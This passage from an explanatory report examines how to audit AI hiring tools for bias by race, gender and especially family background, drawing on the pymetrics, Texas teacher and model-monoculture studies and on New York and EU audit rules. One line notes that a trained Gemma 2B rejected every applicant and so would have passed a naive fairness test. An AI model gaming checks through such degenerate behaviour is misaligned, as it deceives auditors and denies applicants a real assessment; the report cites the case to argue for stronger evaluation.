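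The most accurate method for the group therefore doesn't require assigning a race to any individual. An auditor can run it separately and keep the results away from the model that rates applicants. The same approach would work for family background if researchers had good data linking surnames, schools and addresses to parents' income. An employer could then measure how poorer applicants fare without giving the rating model any more information about them.

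### What a claim of reliable training has to show

To show that training stopped family background from affecting a model's ratings, a developer needs to compare the model before and after training. If the original model never reacted to the cues in the test, the lack of a reaction afterward isn't evidence that training removed it. In that case, the developer can train a known preference for rich applicants into a copy of the model and check whether the method removes it.

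The test then has to use cues absent from training. If the developer trained on schools and surnames, the auditor should try addresses, hobbies, parents' jobs and writing styles, with at least a couple of dozen examples of each. The developer should report an equivalence test for each kind of cue. Where a cue deserves some weight, the auditor should measure how far the model's weight on it is from that amount instead of from zero.

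Testing a trained model on new tasks matters as much as testing it on new cues. A model trained on hiring might ignore signs of family background when it scores CVs but still suggest a lower salary, set a higher interest rate or steer a pupil away from a profession because of them. Tests should also vary the format, since models have given different results when they rate applicants, rank them or make yes-or-no decisions.

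The files and prompts should resemble real ones, with long documents, a description of the employer, a limit on how many applicants can pass, and a batch of scored past cases if the employer intends to supply them.

An auditor also has to look for indirect use. The model may give two applicants equal scores but write a less enthusiastic summary of the poorer one's experience for a human manager. It may treat one applicant's stated income as doubtful and accept another's. It may answer "cannot assess" more often for some groups, so the auditor should count refusals as outcomes. A developer who claims that the model no longer even makes the inference also needs to give the auditor access to the activations for a probe test on new cues.

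Finally, the developer has to report any loss in the model's ability to assess applicants. The trained model should still pick the stronger of two applicants as often as before, lower its scores when an applicant lacks a required qualification, and shortlist a similar share of applicants. Gemma 2B treated all races identically once it rejected every applicant, and it would have scored perfectly on a test without these checks.

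## Evidence from real applicants and systems in use

Researchers who invent applicants' files can choose which details go together. In real applications, the expensive school, the good address and the unpaid internship tend to belong to the same people, who also differ from other applicants in their qualifications. An auditor of a system in use often can't change any of the inputs, and sees only who applied and who got through.

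Suppose a tool recommends 60% of applicants who have done an internship and 20% of those who haven't, and ignores everything else. Of the applicants with professional parents, 60% have done an internship, compared with 30% of the others. The tool will recommend 44% of applicants with professional parents and 32% of the rest. A matched-pair test that changed only the parents' jobs would find no effect, but the employer's records would show a gap of 12 percentage points. An auditor who traced the gap to internships would still have to decide whether internships should count that much, since richer families can more easily support a child through unpaid work.

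### Real applications with altered names

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues made a controlled change to real job applications. Through a public records request, they obtained 1,373 applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview. Language models read the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, then rated each applicant from 1 to 5. As far as the researchers knew, the district didn't use algorithms to assess applicants.

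The researchers first compared GPT-3.5's ratings across groups, as an auditor of a live system might. With a cutoff of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. With a cutoff of 4, white applicants passed more often, and with a cutoff of 3, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise, and differences in qualifications could have produced any of these gaps.

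Gaebler and colleagues then made eight versions of each application, with names, titles and pronouns suggesting a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all released by early 2024, rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated minority applicants moderately higher than white ones, though less so for Mistral's models. GPT-3.5 showed much the same pattern when the interview transcripts were left out, when it was told to follow federal discrimination guidelines, and when the district's name was replaced with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia.

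Removing names and pronouns had little effect on the gaps between real applicants. The redacted files still contained many clues about the applicants, as did the anonymised résumés from Singapore and Sydney. A simple classifier could predict race and gender from the redacted files quite accurately, perhaps using past jobs or ways of speaking.

The study measured race and gender, and its design removed much of the evidence about class. The researchers deleted addresses and replaced every applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. This was a sensible way to isolate race and gender, but readers can learn almost nothing from the results about how the models treat an expensive college or a poor neighbourhood. Researchers could use the original files to test the effect of college by varying it and keeping the name fixed, but they still wouldn't know the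 applicants' real family background. The study's researchers judged race and gender by watching the interviews, which wouldn't work for a parent's occupation.

### A screening tool based on games

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, is the largest study of a hiring system in use, but it examines an older kind of scoring tool, not a language model. It uses records from pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

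The pymetrics games measure traits such as planning, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The tool recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider the others. For the average position, it recommended 58% of applicants.

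This training method could pass on a class advantage even if the classifier had no information about class. If a firm's staff came mostly from well-off families, and such people tended to play the games differently, the classifier would favour applicants who played like the staff. The records contain race, gender and country but no measure of family background, so nobody can check whether this happens.

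Bommasani and colleagues applied American regulators' 80% threshold, the four-fifths rule, to each position separately, and counted a gap as adverse impact only if it was also statistically significant. After a correction for the number of tests, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. In the paper, the 26% and 15% are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives them as shares of applicants.

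The gaps varied by job type. In the table, the impact ratio is a group's recommendation rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

| Type of job | Impact ratio, Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact | Impact ratio, Asian applicants | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 2 of 8 | 0.79 | 1 of 10 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 8 of 48 | 0.85 | 7 of 61 |
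| Management | 0.87 | 5 of 34 | 0.90 | 0 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 16 of 115 | 0.88 | 10 of 140 |
| Sales | 0.94 | 2 of 64 | 0.87 | 1 of 68 |

The engineering figures come from very few positions. If, wherever it showed adverse impact, the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the group it recommended most often, about 41,000 more of their applications would have passed.

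These gaps appeared even though the games displayed no names or schools and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from its models. As of June 2026, the researchers didn't know why the tools were biased (Stanford University, 2026). They had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not calculate a reference weight or tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Adverse impact can prompt a legal investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

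### Why pooled figures looked acceptable

Researchers from pymetrics had earlier analysed all the positions together and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90.

An invented vendor with two clients shows how this can happen. For a sales job, it recommends 174 of 300 Black applicants (58%) and 180 of 300 white ones (60%). For an engineering job, it recommends 36 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white ones. The engineering ratio is 0.60, and the test statistic is

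z = (0.36 − 0.60) / √(0.48 × 0.52 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ −3.4,

where 0.48 is the recommendation rate for both groups combined. Anything beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant, so the engineering job clearly fails. With both jobs pooled, the vendor recommends 52.5% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones. The ratio is 0.875, and the vendor passes.

Stanford HAI gives a different example: a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. Bana, a co-author of the study, said this was roughly what they found (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). But only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare. Positions with small gaps, which dilute the large ones, probably explain more of the pooled result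 than cancellation does.

The same could happen with class. A vendor might favour applicants from rich families for client-facing jobs but treat everyone alike for warehouse jobs, and the average across all its clients would look acceptable.

### Rejection by every employer

Economists and computer scientists worried about shared hiring tools before anyone had data on them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) modelled firms choosing between a shared algorithm and their own, less accurate evaluations. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems with shared components would more often fail the same people.

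In the pymetrics records, 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. The tool rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If decisions were independent and every position had that rejection rate, only about 3% of people would be rejected for all four positions, and 0.02% for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's own rate, and still found that rejection for every position was more common than predicted.

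Even without a shared vendor, though, rejections of real applicants might not be independent, because careful employers working separately would still tend to reject the same poorly suited people. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American firms, and found that rejections matched the independent baseline. But the researchers had made the résumés about equally appealing, so employers had few weak candidates to agree about. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection of real applicants came from sharing a vendor and how much from real differences between them.

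Forty-two models were each used by more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one firm would automatically be rejected by another using the same model, although few people applied to both. An applicant's game results also stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor session could affect every application made in that time.

Bommasani and colleagues then had pymetrics score a sample of applicants with 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants had not applied for. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them. If people applied at random to jobs linked to their own through shared applicants, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

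### How shared errors add up

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of well-qualified applicants. The chance that all five reject such an applicant depends on how often they wrongly reject the same people.

| Source of the errors | Average rejection rate at each employer | Rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 20% | 0.03% |
| Different models that all mark down one school | 20% | 1.2% |
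| One shared model | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, 10% of the qualified applicants attended the school in question. Each employer rejects 65% of them and 15% of the others, which averages 20%. If the decisions are otherwise independent, the share rejected everywhere is

0.10 × 0.65⁵ + 0.90 × 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.0117.

This is about 36 times the rate for unrelated errors, and nearly everyone affected went to that school. An employer who checked only the overall error rate would see 20% in every case.

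Language models from different companies might share errors in this way because they are trained on similar text with similar methods. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) simulated a job market with ten open-weight models. They used data from real vacancies and online career profiles to generate job vacancies and pairs of candidates in 76 occupations. For one candidate in each pair, they varied the name to signal race and gender and the graduation year to signal age. Each model then chose which candidate to call for interview.

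A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. The rate was 5.6% for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% after the further training that turns them into assistants. If a coin toss had decided each model's preference, the rate would have been about 1%.

Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. After the further training, skills, job titles and degrees explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3%, while race, gender and age explained about 1.6%, up from 1.5%. A high exclusion rate is not necessarily unfair, because someone has to lose each comparison and ten perfect judges would all reject the weaker candidate every time.

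The differences between demographic groups are more worrying, because the candidates' qualifications were the same. The trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. They tended to favour Black and female candidates, and exclusion rates for the eight combinations of race, gender and age ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Bone and colleagues did not vary class, and their short profiles omit many of the clues to class that a real résumé contains. If the models also respond in the same way to certain schools or hobbies, the excluded candidates could come disproportionately from particular family backgrounds, but no one has measured this.

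### Names in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study of real chatbot use, examined whether ChatGPT treated its own users differently because of their names, which it can store. The researchers took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different first name. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else.

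The study covered six models and millions of interactions, with names suggesting men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. A language model compared the answers. The researchers found no significant differences in quality, such as accuracy or clarity. Across random English requests, fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers showed a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was higher for story requests, at over 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the other models. People's judgments agreed well with the language model's for gender but less well for race, so the racial results are less certain.

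These results provide little evidence about how models judge applicants. A user asking for help with a CV is in a different position from an applicant whose CV an employer is scoring. Eloundou and colleagues also did not measure class, and changing a user's name does not test the effects of their topic or writing style.

The later study by Neplenbroek and colleagues kept each participant's own topics and style. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between conversations. Where gaps between demographic groups were significant, the most distinct groups differed by about $360 on average, and no gap exceeded $571. The data include no information about the participants' parents.

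### Why class gaps are hard to measure

American companies with at least 100 employees must report the race and sex of their staff every year, but no similar requirement covers parents' income or occupation. Family background is also harder to record. Applicants may not know what their parents earned, a job title can mean different things in different countries, and some people will reasonably ask why an employer wants to know.

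Even race is missing from the pymetrics records for 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect it. Bommasani and colleagues had no names from which to estimate race, and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it. They expect that they undercounted the harm as a result.

Voluntary surveys are the most direct way to get the missing data on applicants' class background. British employers that collect this information often ask what job the main earner in the household did when the applicant was about 14. The answers should go only to the auditor, and the employer should collect them before applicants hear the result, since rejection may affect who responds.

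A survey of applicants for one position may still be too small. The average position in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications. If 40% of applicants answered and a fifth of those came from working-class families, the auditor could compare about 190 working-class applicants with 770 others. With recommendation rates near 50%, the comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 11 percentage points or more. Combining similar positions would help if the auditor compared applicants within each position before averaging the results.

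Area data can cover applicants who don't answer questions about their family background. An auditor could match each applicant's postcode to official figures on local income, or their school to the share of its pupils from poor families. But an area is only a rough guide to a person's background, so this method can understate a gap. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of applicants from rich families and 40% of those from poor ones. If rich families account for 70% of applicants from wealthier areas and 30% of those from poorer areas, the tool will recommend 47% of applicants from wealthier areas and 43% from poorer ones, a gap of 4 points instead of 10.

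The auditor can recover the true gap by dividing 4 by 0.4, the difference between 70% and 30%. This works only if the tool treats people from similar families alike wherever they live, which a tool that reads the address may not do. An adult's current address may also reveal little about the home they grew up in. A small survey could check for both problems by asking some applicants about their parents and comparing their answers with the area data.

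Researchers also have difficulty getting access to decisions. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records under an agreement that prevented the company from editing or blocking their research, and they doubt that other vendors will volunteer to do the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already requires of very large online platforms. No vendor appears to have released comparable records for a language model that screens applicants.

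### What audit rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the audit to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the categories that employers report to the federal government. The audit doesn't have to cover social origin, parents' occupation or any other measure of class.

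The law has weaknesses even for race and sex. Gaebler and colleagues point out that it requires nothing further when there is a disparity, and that employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Only 19 audits appeared in its first six months. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance seems to let an auditor merge data from several employers, which is how the gaps at pymetrics went unnoticed. They recommend measuring adverse impact separately for each position.

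A clean vendor audit may not protect an employer either. Bana told Dunham that the hiring firm bears the legal risk. In an ongoing case against the software company Workday, a judge has ruled that a vendor can also count as an employer under federal discrimination law. The plaintiff alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, not by class.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The duties for such systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them from August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give, partly because technical standards were late. Most of these standards are still in development.

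As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. That examination should arguably include family background, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers social origin. But the Act doesn't prescribe a test for social origin or set a threshold like the American four-fifths rule, and it doesn't require anyone to collect the information about applicants' parents that a test would need.
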